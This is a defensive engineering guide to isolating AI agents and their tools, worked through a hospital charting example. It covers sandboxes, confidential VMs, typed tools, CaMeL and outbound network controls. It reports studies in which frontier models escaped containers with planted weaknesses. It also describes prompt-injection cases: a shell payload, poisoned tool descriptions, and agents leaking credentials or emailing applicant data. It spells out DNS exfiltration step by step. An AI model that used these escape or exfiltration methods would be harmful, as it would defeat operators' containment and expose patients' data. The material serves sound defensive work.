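A hostile program that takes over a microVM's kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or the virtual machine monitor to escape. The monitor is the program on the host that runs the microVM and imitates its few devices. Firecracker, the monitor that Amazon uses for its Lambda service, has about 50,000 lines of code, according to *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020). Firecracker runs under a seccomp filter and other restrictions, so an attacker who took it over would have to get past those too. Kata Containers, a related project, gives every container its own virtual machine.

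*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing product called Edera, examined seven container escapes discovered between 2022 and 2024 and concluded that a separate kernel would have stopped them all. It based this on an analysis of the design, apparently without testing it. Hypervisors also have flaws. Xen, for example, was vulnerable to a processor-related one that, according to gVisor's *Security Model*, hostile code could exploit without any particular system call.

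### WebAssembly and separate machines

WebAssembly is hard to place in this order. A WebAssembly module is a program compiled for an imaginary processor, and a runtime on the host translates it into real instructions. The module has its own memory and can call only the functions that the runtime gives it, so it can't open a file unless one of those functions does that. But a flaw in the runtime could give the module all the runtime's privileges on the host, so a cautious builder would put the runtime in a sandbox. The personal blog tianpan.co (2026) reports that modules start almost instantly but that much of Python's scientific software doesn't work in them. The hospital's charting tool would probably need that software.

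A separate physical machine shares neither a kernel nor a processor with the rest of the runtime, so it also prevents leaks through shared hardware, which can affect virtual machines too. An attacker who took it over would gain access to that machine and anything it could reach over the network. The hospital would have to pay for a server that was often idle, and wipe it between patients. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes a cheaper arrangement that gives each harness a dedicated virtual machine on a closed-off part of the network, and riskier work a separate cloud account as well.

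### Start-up times

Published start-up times differ widely, partly because researchers time different things. The table adds measurements from *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021). All times are in milliseconds.

| Source | Process sandbox | Docker container | gVisor | Firecracker | Kata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* | – | 100 | 190 | – | Over 600 |
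| *Goldilocks Isolation* | – | 572 | 684 | 2,422 | 1,913 |
| Wang and Zheng | 6 | 300 | 200 | 100 | – |

Firecracker's developers claim that a microVM takes 125 milliseconds to go from start to running an application and uses less than 5 megabytes of extra memory. The figure of 2,422 also includes starting a container inside the microVM. Wang and Zheng describe testing only Sandlock and Docker, so their other figures presumably come from elsewhere.

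Loading a program's libraries and data may slow start-up more than the boundary does. *Readie* (2026) attributes long start-up times to this loading. An operator can start microVMs in advance and keep them ready. An extra second per chart would be acceptable for the hospital, but the same delay on every command would noticeably slow a coding agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute.

Once a tool is running, gVisor slows it most if it makes many system calls. Edera, a competitor, cites a 2019 measurement in which these calls took 2 to 11 times as long as normal, but gVisor has since changed its default method of intercepting them. Programs that mainly do calculations lose little speed, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*.

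### How well containers hold against current models

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave models a command line in a container and told them to escape. They prepared 18 containers, each with a known weakness, such as a careless setting or an old kernel flaw. Every container ran inside a virtual machine so that an escape would do no harm.

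Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each escaped in about half of their runs, and many runs cost only about a dollar. Both succeeded 40% of the time at the middle of five difficulty levels and never at the two hardest. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, escaped from each of the 18 containers at least once in five attempts. In all 14 runs where it failed, the sandbox had stopped responding after the model's attempts to break out. The newer models could use 40 times as many tokens per run as the older ones, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tokens.

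These rates don't apply to a fully patched and carefully configured container, because the researchers planted the weaknesses and nobody was monitoring the models. The tests also didn't include hypervisor flaws, so they don't show how well a microVM would contain a model. However, the models found four ways out that the researchers had left open by mistake. Specialists in container security made these mistakes, so a hospital's IT department probably will too.

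Marchand and colleagues advise developers to assume by default that ordinary Docker isolation is insufficient. They cite similar advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor boundary as the minimum, with a container inside it.

### Nesting a sandbox in a confidential VM

A tool sandbox protects the host from the program inside it. gVisor (2019), for example, lists the host's operating system and other applications as what it protects from an untrusted program. A confidential VM instead protects the programs inside it from the host's operator, but it doesn't separate those programs from one another.

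If the hospital runs its charting tool in a microVM on an ordinary server, a planted program can't easily reach the host, but the operator can read the blood results in the microVM's memory. A confidential VM prevents the operator from reading them, but if the tool runs there beside the harness with no sandbox, the planted program might read other patients' records or the password to the record system. Like any virtual machine, the confidential VM shields the physical host from the program, but this doesn't protect the hospital's secrets, which are inside the VM.

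The hospital can get both protections by running the sandbox inside the confidential VM. Process rules, containers and WebAssembly runtimes are ordinary software, so they should work there, and gVisor has a mode that needs no virtualization hardware. A microVM would need nested virtualization (a virtual machine inside another one), which a confidential VM may not support. The simplest designs therefore leave the tool and the harness on the same kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could expose everything in the VM.

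A tool running in its own confidential VM doesn't share a kernel with the harness. With Confidential Containers, the hospital could do this by putting the tool in its own pod. The harness and the tool would then need an encrypted connection, and somebody would have to check the evidence from both VMs. The escape results justify this extra work for a tool that runs whatever code the model writes.

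Even this design doesn't protect the data that the harness gives the tool. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes a sandbox's boundary with its host from its boundary with the network. A planted program that cannot reach the host could still send the blood results to an outside address, unless the hospital also restricts the tool's connections.

### What the tool must not reach

A strong sandbox doesn't protect a password that is already inside it. NVIDIA's Red Team found access tokens in configuration files, command histories and environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts). When network rules stopped the testers from sending credentials out directly, they could often persuade the agent to reveal them in the chat. So the hospital should fetch the blood results through the harness or a separate credential service and pass the charting tool only the numbers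 it needs.

The tool also must not change files that other programs will later run or read settings from. A start-up script runs when a user opens a command line, and an agent's configuration file may list commands to run at certain moments, often outside the sandbox. A tool that can edit either file can get its code run outside the sandbox without having to break out. The sandbox's settings need the same protection, or the tool could give itself access to more folders.

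NVIDIA's guidance for coding agents makes three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known, approved destinations.
- Block writing to files outside the working folder.
- Block writing to the agent's configuration files wherever they are, with no option for the user to approve an exception through the agent.

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the file restrictions, because its rules also cover any programs that a tool starts. The guidance also recommends blocking reads outside the working folder and confining the whole programming environment, not just its command-line tool. A user's approval of an exception should apply only once. Credentials should be short-lived and limited to the task. Operators should destroy and rebuild sandboxes regularly so that secrets and old files don't accumulate. For the hospital, a new sandbox for each chart would keep one patient's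 results away from the next patient's program.

This guidance recommends a separate kernel but does not require one, and it lists kernel flaws among the dangers that remain after the mandatory controls. Making a separate kernel optional may be reasonable for a programmer's laptop, where the alternative is often no sandbox at all. In Prasakis's informal survey of 68 people who use coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. A hospital server with many patients' records needs the stronger boundary that a separate kernel provides.

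### Grading two designs

georgebuilds.pages.dev's *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* offers a way to compare such designs. It scores seven layers of protection separately, because a product can be strong in one and have nothing in another. aliathiullah, in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, reproduces the detailed rules, which grade the strength of each layer from 0 to 4.

| Strength | Meaning | Example |
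|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Open network |
| 1 | The confined program can get around the control | A proxy setting that programs can ignore |
| 2 | Separate software enforces the control, but the operator can change it | Ordinary container |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the control, and nobody can loosen it during the session | Landlock or seccomp |
| 4 | The processor enforces the separation, or the resource doesn't exist in the sandbox | MicroVM, or no network device |

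The rules also give gVisor a 3. They don't score human approval at all, because the person provides the protection and not the sandbox.

The grades below apply the taxonomy's rules to two versions of the hospital's charting tool. Design A runs the tool in a microVM on an ordinary server, with an open network and the record system's password in an environment variable. Design B runs the tool under gVisor inside a confidential VM, with no network device, and keeps the password in a vault on another machine.

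| Layer | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4 | 3 |
| Limits on memory and processor time | 4 | 3 |
| Files | 4 | 3 |
| Network | 0 | 3 |
| Credentials | 0 | 4 |
| Rules about permitted actions | 0 | 0 |
| Logging | 1: start and stop only | 2: every command |

The lack of a network device would normally mean a score of 4. Design B scores 3 because a program that escaped from gVisor could use the confidential VM's network, and under the taxonomy a layer can't score higher than the boundary it depends on.

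Design A isolates the tool from its host machine more strongly but protects patients' data far less well. The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2, according to *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder. Only design B meets this standard. The taxonomy's author says the most common setup is a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, and calls it "a false sense of security".

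The grades don't reflect design B's protection against the data-centre operator. An ordinary microVM and a confidential VM both score 4 for separation, and the taxonomy's seven threats don't include a dishonest host. The scoring is also inconsistent. Under the rules, a tool that can see every credential scores 0, but E2B, a commercial sandbox, scores 1 even though the agent can freely read the secrets in its environment variables.

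Most of the published scores come from product documents, not tests. TechRadar's contributor also tried to grade the environment that OpenAI's agents left when they broke into Hugging Face. He rated its network boundary a 2, but the public reports gave too little detail to grade most layers. He adds that no layer covers what happens after a sandbox fails, such as how quickly someone can stop the agent and replace stolen credentials.

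## Tools that offer no way to run arbitrary code

A sandbox lets any program run but limits what it can reach. A builder can also give the agent no way to run programs, so that a planted instruction cannot start one.

An arbitrary code path is any route by which text from the model can run as a program. A shell tool is the clearest example, because the operating system runs whatever command the model writes. Forough and colleagues cite an evaluation in which over 75% of malicious shell commands ran successfully on agents without a sandbox. The opposite design is a closed set of typed tools, each with one fixed function and all of its code written in advance by programmers. The model only chooses a tool and fills in its arguments, which must match a declared format.

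Some agents can't work this way. NVIDIA points out that a coding agent has to run its code to test it. Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing applications, contrasts such general-purpose assistants with shared agents, which an organisation builds for a specific task. A shared agent's tools are ordinary web services, so the company thinks existing security practices can protect them and that the word "sandbox" has little meaning there. The hospital's letter-writing agent is a shared agent.

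### Replacing a shell with three typed tools

Suppose the hospital's programmers had started with a single shell tool. To find a patient's medicines, the model would write a command such as `records medicines 40718265`. It could use the same tool to query the drug database, print a letter or delete the disk. The programmers could replace the shell with these tools:

| Tool | Arguments | Check before it runs |
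|---|---|---|
| `get_record` | Patient number; section of the record | The doctor may see this patient |
| `check_interaction` | Two codes from the hospital's drug list | Both codes are on the list |
| `draft_letter` | Patient number; recipient's number; text of the letter | The recipient is in the register of doctors |

A schema declares what each argument may contain. For `get_record`, it could look like this:

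```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "patient_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$"},
    "section": {"enum": ["medicines", "blood_results", "letters"]}
  },
  "required": ["patient_id", "section"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The pattern accepts exactly eight digits, and the last setting refuses any argument that the schema doesn't list. The harness makes this comparison in ordinary code. It also checks the doctor's permission, using the doctor's login and nothing that the model wrote. For the medicines section, it then runs a query that a programmer wrote in advance:

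```
SELECT drug, dose FROM medicines WHERE patient_id = ?
```

The question mark holds a place for the patient number, which the harness sends to the database separately.

Now suppose that a planted instruction makes the model give this as the patient number:

```
40718265; cat /etc/records/password
```

A shell treats the semicolon as the end of one command, so it would look up the medicines and then print the password file. The typed tool rejects the request because the argument contains characters other than digits. Even if the programmer had forgotten the digits-only pattern, the database would search for a patient whose number was that entire string and find nobody.

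### Tools that hide an interpreter

An interpreter is a program that reads text and carries it out as instructions. Many tools contain one, and a tool's schema doesn't reveal it, because the schema can declare the interpreter's input as ordinary text. To check for one, a reviewer can trace all text the model controls to where it ends up, including any files the tool writes. The tool can run arbitrary code if a program there will treat the text as instructions, or use it to fetch instructions, and those instructions can do more than the tool's owner has approved.

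| Tool | What carries out the instructions | Arbitrary code path? | Closed alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form SQL (the usual database language) | The database | Usually: a query may change other tables, and some databases can start programs | Fixed queries with parameters |
| Package installation | The installer, which may run scripts in the package | Yes: the package's author chooses the code | An administrator installs packages beforehand |
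| Templates | The program that fills in the template | Yes, if the model writes a template that can contain code | The model supplies only the values |
| Writing configuration files | Whatever program later reads the file | Yes, if a setting can name a command | A tool that changes one setting to a listed value |
| Documents with macros | The office program that opens the document | Yes, if the model can write the macro | A format without macros |
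| Browser | The browser, and any site it can open | Yes, on the open web | A fixed request to one known site |
| Plug-in loader | The harness or the plug-in's own process | Yes: the model can add tools that nobody reviewed | A fixed list of reviewed plug-ins |

The answer can depend on the database account's permissions. If the account can only read one table of drug names, even free-form SQL can't do anything the hospital hasn't approved, except slow the database down.

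Configuration files are an easily missed way to run code because the tool that writes them runs nothing itself. NVIDIA cites the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect tools to agents, as an example. The settings for a local MCP server include the shell command that starts it, so a model that can edit the settings can choose the command. If the settings file is in a shared code repository, the command may reach everyone who copies the repository.

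A strict schema may do very little to limit what an agent can do with a browser. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) compares an email tool with a tool that clicks at a point on the screen. The email tool has fields for the recipient, subject and text, so it is clear what a call will do. The click tool takes only two coordinates, but a click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that point. Nobody can approve a click in advance without knowing what will be on the screen.

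A plug-in's description can also do harm before anyone runs the plug-in. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested systems in which a small model picks tools from a large catalogue. When that model was an ordinary prompted language model, a poisoned tool description could completely control its choice.

### Does a closed tool set confine the agent?

A vendor might argue that because the tool set is closed, the agent can do only what the hospital approved. This argument needs five premises:

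1. The model can affect the outside world only by calling tools.
2. Nobody can add or change a tool while the agent is running.
3. Each tool does only what its owner believes it does.
4. The hospital approves of every call that passes the checks, whatever data the call contains.
5. If the hospital approves of each call, it approves of any sequence of them.

Careful engineering can make the premises about the tools themselves true, but some flaws are easy to miss. For example, if the doctor's chat window loads pictures from web addresses in the model's answer, the model can contact outside systems without calling a tool.

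A schema cannot guarantee that the hospital would approve of every call that fits it. The planted instruction to copy another patient's diagnosis into the letter still works if the doctor may see both patients. Every check passes because the patient number has eight digits, the recipient is a registered doctor, and the letter is free text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) makes the same point about sandboxes. If a sandbox permits email, a misled agent can put confidential data into a plausible email.

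A sequence of calls can cause trouble even when every call contains the right data. Looking up one patient is routine, but looking up four hundred in a row amounts to copying the database. Checks on single calls also can't enforce a rule that requires the agent to make a call, because if the agent breaks the rule, there is no call to check. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team whose agent must close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes.

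A closed tool set is still worth having because it limits a misled agent to a list of calls that somebody can read. It also makes attestation more informative, since the measured harness and tools determine that list. But the hospital still needs some control over which calls the agent combines and which data goes into them.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan and tracking the data

CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a design for both purposes. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it builds on a two-model pattern he proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. The Google DeepMind paper identified a weakness in this pattern. If the quarantined model looks for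 an email address in a poisoned document, it may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the file there.

Here is how CaMeL would handle the doctor's letter about the blood thinner:

1. The privileged model receives the doctor's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no patient data. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python:

```
letters = get_record("40718265", "letters")
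gp = ask_quarantined("Who is the family doctor?", letters, DoctorNumber)
draft_letter("40718265", gp, "I have started your patient on ...")
```

2. A custom interpreter runs the program. It accepts only part of the Python language and leaves out, for instance, loops with no fixed end. The program can call the hospital's tools but has no other access to the machine, so it isn't an arbitrary code path.

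3. The quarantined model reads the letters and returns a value of the declared type, here a doctor's number. If a letter contains an instruction to look up another patient, nothing happens, because the plan has no such call and the quarantined model can't add one.

4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, which CaMeL calls capabilities. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A value inherits the labels of everything that went into it, so `gp` carries the label of the scanned letters.

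5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool, a short function that examines the arguments and their labels. The hospital's policy might accept a recipient only from the patient's registration entry. It would then refuse this letter or ask the doctor to confirm the recipient.

The third step protects the sequence of calls, and the labels and policies protect the data in them. Willison also points out that the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine, which keeps the tools' output private from the company that hosts the privileged model.

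The design's inventors acknowledge that someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and that requests for confirmation bring back the problem of users who approve without looking. CaMeL also assumes that the user's own request is trustworthy. If a doctor pasted an email containing a planted instruction into the request, the privileged model would see that instruction.

### Benchmark results, then and later

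The original tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks, such as banking and travel booking, with malicious instructions planted in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that almost no attacks succeeded and that task performance was comparable. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, report that 67% of tasks were completed.

Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but show a much larger drop in the number of tasks it completes. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. CaMeL succeeded in 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 of 48 with them on. The exact figures call for some caution because both papers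 present a rival design and the SecureClaw comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL. The drop from 32 to 18 is stronger evidence, because the rest of the system stayed the same when the policies were turned on.

Part of the loss may come from planning everything at once. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) presents a system that also tracks data but can plan in several rounds, and reports that this removes almost all the loss.

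Garby and colleagues also worked out how much of the protection comes from the fixed plan. In 97 of 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attack required a tool call that the plan would never contain. A plan to summarise recent payments, for instance, has no step that sends money. In the other 47, the attack could succeed within the plan, so stopping it depends on labels and policies.

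Their study found several weaknesses:

- One task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's author could choose which tools ran. It had built an interpreter out of permitted calls. With the policies off, two attacks got through this way.
- Another task told the agent to pay a bill as described in a file. An attacker who replaces the file's contents changes the payment, and labels can't distinguish this from the user's wishes, because the user asked the agent to trust the file.
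- Placing an untrusted value inside a longer piece of text could remove its untrusted label.
- CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it. If the secret causes the program to leave the variable alone, no label appears, and the variable can carry the secret out.

An outsider would struggle to exploit the last of these because the privileged model writes the program before any planted text reaches it. It matters more if the privileged model is the adversary or if someone has tampered with the user's request.

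CaMeL's protection also doesn't carry over automatically when agents call one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction, which the first two agents treated as data. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent took the whole request as its user's instructions, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. An agent that accepts free text from another agent is therefore a hidden interpreter for English. The researchers' remedy is to send instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with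 the separate channels, with some reduction in completed tasks.

Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's plan against rules about sequences of steps before any tool runs. Their software converts the plan into a diagram of possible steps and searches it for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends a description of the path to the privileged model, which writes another plan. A hospital could use this to require a drug-interaction check before every letter about a new medicine.

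Foerster and colleagues tried the CaMeL design on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to prepare for every screen that might appear, so its plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also still mislead them without changing the plan. For example, if the plan included closing a cookie notice, an attacker could draw a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent would click it and open the attacker's site.

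### The case for letting agents write code

The main objection to closed tool sets is that agents are useful because they can write and run programs. An agent that can run code can write a script that makes fifty calls, filters the results and returns one line, whereas ordinary tool calls require another round through the model for every action.

Published comparisons mostly favour code. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 14 models in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*. Code did at least as well on 11 of them, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 percentage points. Three older models lost 20 to 27 points because they wrote line breaks incorrectly, which crashed their scripts. The test used stand-in tools that did no real work, so it measured whether models requested the right calls, not whether they finished a job.

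Rai's test did require finished jobs, in a simulated company with 42 tools. He registered his analysis in advance and tested three open models.

| Model | Success with ordinary calls | Success with scripts | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 70% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 90% |

The gain for Gemma was too small to be conclusive. The scripts also depended on notes describing what each tool returns. When Rai removed those notes, success with scripts fell to 66% for Gemma and 16% for Nemotron, below their results with ordinary calls.

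Other work suggests why code helps. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) found that, among failed runs from producing training data, about 26% of those using ordinary tool calls had run out of permitted steps, compared with 0.02% of those in which the model wrote Python. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports 14% higher success with 65% fewer tokens for robots that GPT-6 Astra controlled through code.

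These results are a strong argument against making a model request every action separately, but a much weaker one for giving it a shell. The scripts in Patel's and Rai's tests called listed tools and processed the results, which requires loops and arithmetic but no access to files, the network or other programs. A restricted interpreter could run such scripts, although neither study tested one. The argument for allowing arbitrary code is much stronger for a coding agent, because its job requires running new programs.

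### Compromises

CaMeL's interpreter, for example, runs a restricted language. The hospital's agent could write a short program that fetches a year of blood results, picks out the abnormal ones and puts them in a letter, but the program could not open a file. Like a WebAssembly runtime, the interpreter should run in a sandbox in case it has a flaw.

Tallam and Miller would replace Python with a language made for this purpose, because Python programs can inspect and alter themselves, which makes it hard to prove what they can't do. Garby and colleagues built such a language, with a machine-checked proof that secrets don't reach public outputs. Their agent succeeded in 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, the attack succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs under attack, both times because the agent's plan can declare some untrusted data trustworthy. The paper also counts it as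 a disadvantage that models have never seen the language before.

WebAssembly suits tools that programmers write and others have to review, because each module declares the functions it needs from the runtime. If the drug-interaction tool declares only a function that reads the drug list, a reviewer knows that even a faulty or malicious version can't open a patient's record. The declaration doesn't control how a module uses those functions, so a module that is allowed to send letters can still send the wrong one.

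If the model must write ordinary code, the builder can confine that code to a separate sandbox and keep the other tools closed. Octopus Deploy quotes OpenAI's advice to keep approvals and the choice of tools in trusted infrastructure and to use the sandbox only for running commands and handling files. The harness should accept only an image from the hospital's charting tool and treat it as untrusted, since a planted program could draw an instruction in it for the model to read.

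Most doctors wouldn't need a charting tool that runs code. A typed tool that takes a patient number, a blood test, two dates and a chart type would cover nearly everything they ask for. The hospital could reserve the Python version for its statisticians.

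## Blocking outbound connections from inference servers and tool sandboxes

A planted program that cannot break out of its sandbox can still send patient data to a stranger if the sandbox has a network connection. The usual protection is default-deny networking, in which the operator lists the destinations a machine may contact and the network blocks all other connections. NVIDIA points out that this also stops an attacker from opening a remote shell to run commands in the sandbox.

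The number of outside destinations to allow depends on the component. An inference server may need none, while a tool usually has to contact at least one.

### What an inference server needs from the network

An inference server doesn't have to open a connection to receive requests or return answers, because the harness connects to it and the server replies over the same connection. If a model is spread over several machines, their GPUs also have to exchange intermediate results. None of this requires the public internet.

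vLLM's *Security*, a documentation page for a widely used open-source inference server, warns that vLLM sends traffic between machines unencrypted. PyTorch, the library underneath, accepts connections from anywhere without checking who is connecting. Operators therefore have to put the machines on an isolated network. At the hospital, this would not be enough, because the data-centre operator owns that network too. If the model ran in two confidential VMs, the operator could read the intermediate results passing between them. vLLM leaves encryption to separate software, such as an IPsec tunnel.

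A firewall also has to limit who can connect to the server. vLLM can require a key from its callers, but the key protects only some of the functions on its web interface. Anyone who can reach the server can use the others without a key to run the model, pause it or update its weights. That includes the hospital's own tool sandboxes if they are on the same network.

### What serving software does by default

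Serving software also makes connections unrelated to answering requests. Operators often start a server with the name of a model on Hugging Face, and the server downloads the files. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* gives a start command that does this and also passes the server a Hugging Face access token. vLLM has several methods for running across machines, and one of them copies such tokens to every machine unless the operator excludes them.

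Some models come with their own Python code, which the server has to run to load them. SGLang, another inference server, doesn't run such code unless the operator allows it. Intel's serving container can enable the code automatically. According to Intel's *Security*, the container checks the model's configuration for signs of such code or requests a list of the model's files from Hugging Face. If it finds any, it enables the code and logs that it did so. If Hugging Face doesn't respond, the container starts with the code disabled.

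vLLM also reports on its own use. vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* lists what it sends, including the cloud provider, the type of GPU, the amount of memory and the model's architecture. The example contains no prompts or answers. The source code of vLLM shows that a report goes out every ten minutes. Hugging Face's own server, Text Generation Inference, sends a signal every 15 minutes when it runs in a Docker container, as Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics* explains. The hospital should switch these reports off as well as blocking them. Otherwise the firewall's log will fill up with refused reports, and an administrator may overlook a refusal that matters.

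Images are a more serious problem. A request to a model that accepts images may contain a web address instead of the image, so whoever writes the request can choose where the server connects to fetch it. An attacker can use this for server-side request forgery, making a server send a request that the attacker could not send directly. The address might belong to an internal database or to the cloud's metadata service, which gives a virtual machine information about itself and sometimes credentials. vLLM lets the operator list the permitted domains. Its documentation also suggests refusing redirects, since a permitted site could redirect the server to a forbidden one.

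OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in this feature. It explains that the software managing the servers cannot easily distinguish requests vLLM makes for its own purposes from those a user caused. That distinction is unnecessary if the server cannot connect to any outside destination. The harness can instead fetch an image and put the image itself in the request.

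| Connection | Default | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM downloads a model | On, if the operator gives a Hugging Face name and the files are not on disk | Copy the files beforehand and set `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` |
| SGLang runs code supplied with a model | Off | Leave out `--trust-remote-code` |
| vLLM reports its use | On | Set `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1` |
| vLLM fetches images from any domain | On | Set `--allowed-media-domains` and `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0` |
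| vLLM offers demonstration tools for browsing and running Python | Off | Leave out `--tool-server demo` |

vLLM finds the model without any network calls when its files are on disk and the offline setting is on, according to *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment*, a thread on the project's forum.

The hospital's server also has to download the encrypted weights and get their key from the key broker while it starts. It needs neither connection afterwards, so the hospital can block both before any patient data arrives. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) recommends the same order for tool sandboxes, which can download their software first and then lose network access.

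### Layers of restriction

All the settings in the table are inside the server, so an attacker who took over the server could ignore them. The restriction has to be enforced from outside the program it confines, and several layers are better than one because each has gaps.

| Layer | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No network interface | All direct network traffic, including name lookups | Files and sockets shared with other programs |
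| Local socket to one gateway | Sending data to a destination of the program's choice | Whatever the gateway forwards |
| Firewall that refuses by default | Unlisted connections, even from a program that has escaped its sandbox | Anything sent to a permitted address |
| Controlled name lookup | Data hidden in the names that a program looks up | Connections to a numeric address |
| Outbound proxy that reads encrypted requests | Forbidden actions at a permitted site | Data hidden in a permitted request |

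Linux can start a program in a namespace that contains no network interface, so the kernel has no device on which to send the program's data. An inference server in such a namespace can still receive requests through a local socket, a special file that lets two programs on the same machine exchange data. A small gateway program at the other end of the socket holds the network connection and passes requests in and answers out. An attacker who took over the inference server could hide stolen data in an answer, but the gateway would deliver that answer only to the harness.

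A server that runs a model jointly with other machines needs a network interface for the GPU traffic between them. The firewall is the main restriction on that interface, and it should permit connections only to the other machines running the model.

The firewall also has to block addresses inside the data centre that a program doesn't need. For example, vLLM's demonstration Python tool runs code written by the model in a container that has no network isolation by default. The code may be able to reach the local network, the cloud's metadata service and the inference server's internal ports. An attacker who plants an instruction for the model could therefore use the tool to attack the server that runs it.

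### Why a proxy setting enforces nothing

Many sandboxes set an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY` to the address of an outbound proxy. Programs that check this variable send their web requests through the proxy, but nothing forces a program to check it. Some harmless programs ignore it, and a program planted by an attacker can delete it or connect directly. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy therefore gives such a setting a strength of only 1 out of 4.

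To enforce the use of a proxy, the operator has to remove every other route. The sandbox's network then leads only to the proxy, and the firewall accepts outbound connections only from the proxy. Ordinary programs still use the proxy environment variable to find where to send their requests, but a program that ignores it gets an error. An administrator can test this by deleting the variable inside the sandbox and trying to open an outside website. If the page loads, programs can bypass the proxy.

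### Name lookup as a way out

To connect to a website by name, a program first asks a resolver, a server that looks up the site's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS). Administrators often leave DNS open when they block everything else, and a program can use it to send data to an attacker without connecting to the attacker's server.

Suppose a planted program in the charting tool has learned that patient 40718265 tested positive for an infection, and the attacker owns the domain `attacker.example`:

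1. The program asks the hospital's resolver for the address of `40718265-positive.attacker.example`.
2. The resolver doesn't know this name, so it forwards the question to the server responsible for `attacker.example`.
3. The attacker runs that server and reads the patient's number and result in its log.

The only traffic visible to the hospital's firewall is between a sandbox and the hospital's own resolver. A DNS name can be about 250 characters long. If 200 of those characters carry data, sending a 10,000-character record takes 50 lookups.

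NVIDIA recommends restricting lookups to designated, trusted resolvers. This stops a program from sending lookups directly to the attacker's server, but a trusted resolver will still forward the lookup in step 2 unless it is configured to refuse. The resolver therefore needs an allowlist of its own. An entry that covers every name under a domain can reopen the channel if outsiders can register names there, as they can with many hosting companies.

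A sandbox with an enforced proxy doesn't need a DNS resolver. The program gives the proxy the site's name, and the proxy looks up the address only if the name is on the allowlist. If the proxy did the lookup before checking the name, any data hidden in the name would already have left. The proxy should also check the address it gets back, because the owner of a permitted outside domain could point it at one of the hospital's internal machines.

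### Reading requests and adding credentials

An ordinary proxy passes encrypted web traffic through without decrypting it, so it can identify the site a program connects to but not the page or account. Filtering by site therefore works poorly when the site has many customers. If the hospital permits a file-sharing site, for example, a planted program can upload patient records to the attacker's account on it.

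A proxy can apply finer rules if it decrypts the request. The hospital creates its own certificate authority and sets up the sandbox to trust it. When a program connects to the drug database, the proxy presents a certificate that the hospital's authority has signed for the database's hostname. The proxy decrypts the request, checks it against the rules and opens a second encrypted connection to the real database, whose certificate it verifies. Some programs will fail with this setup because they accept only the site's own certificate. The proxy can also read all the patient data that passes through it, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base. If it ran on an ordinary server in the rented data centre, the operator could read the data that the confidential VM was supposed to hide from the proxy's memory.

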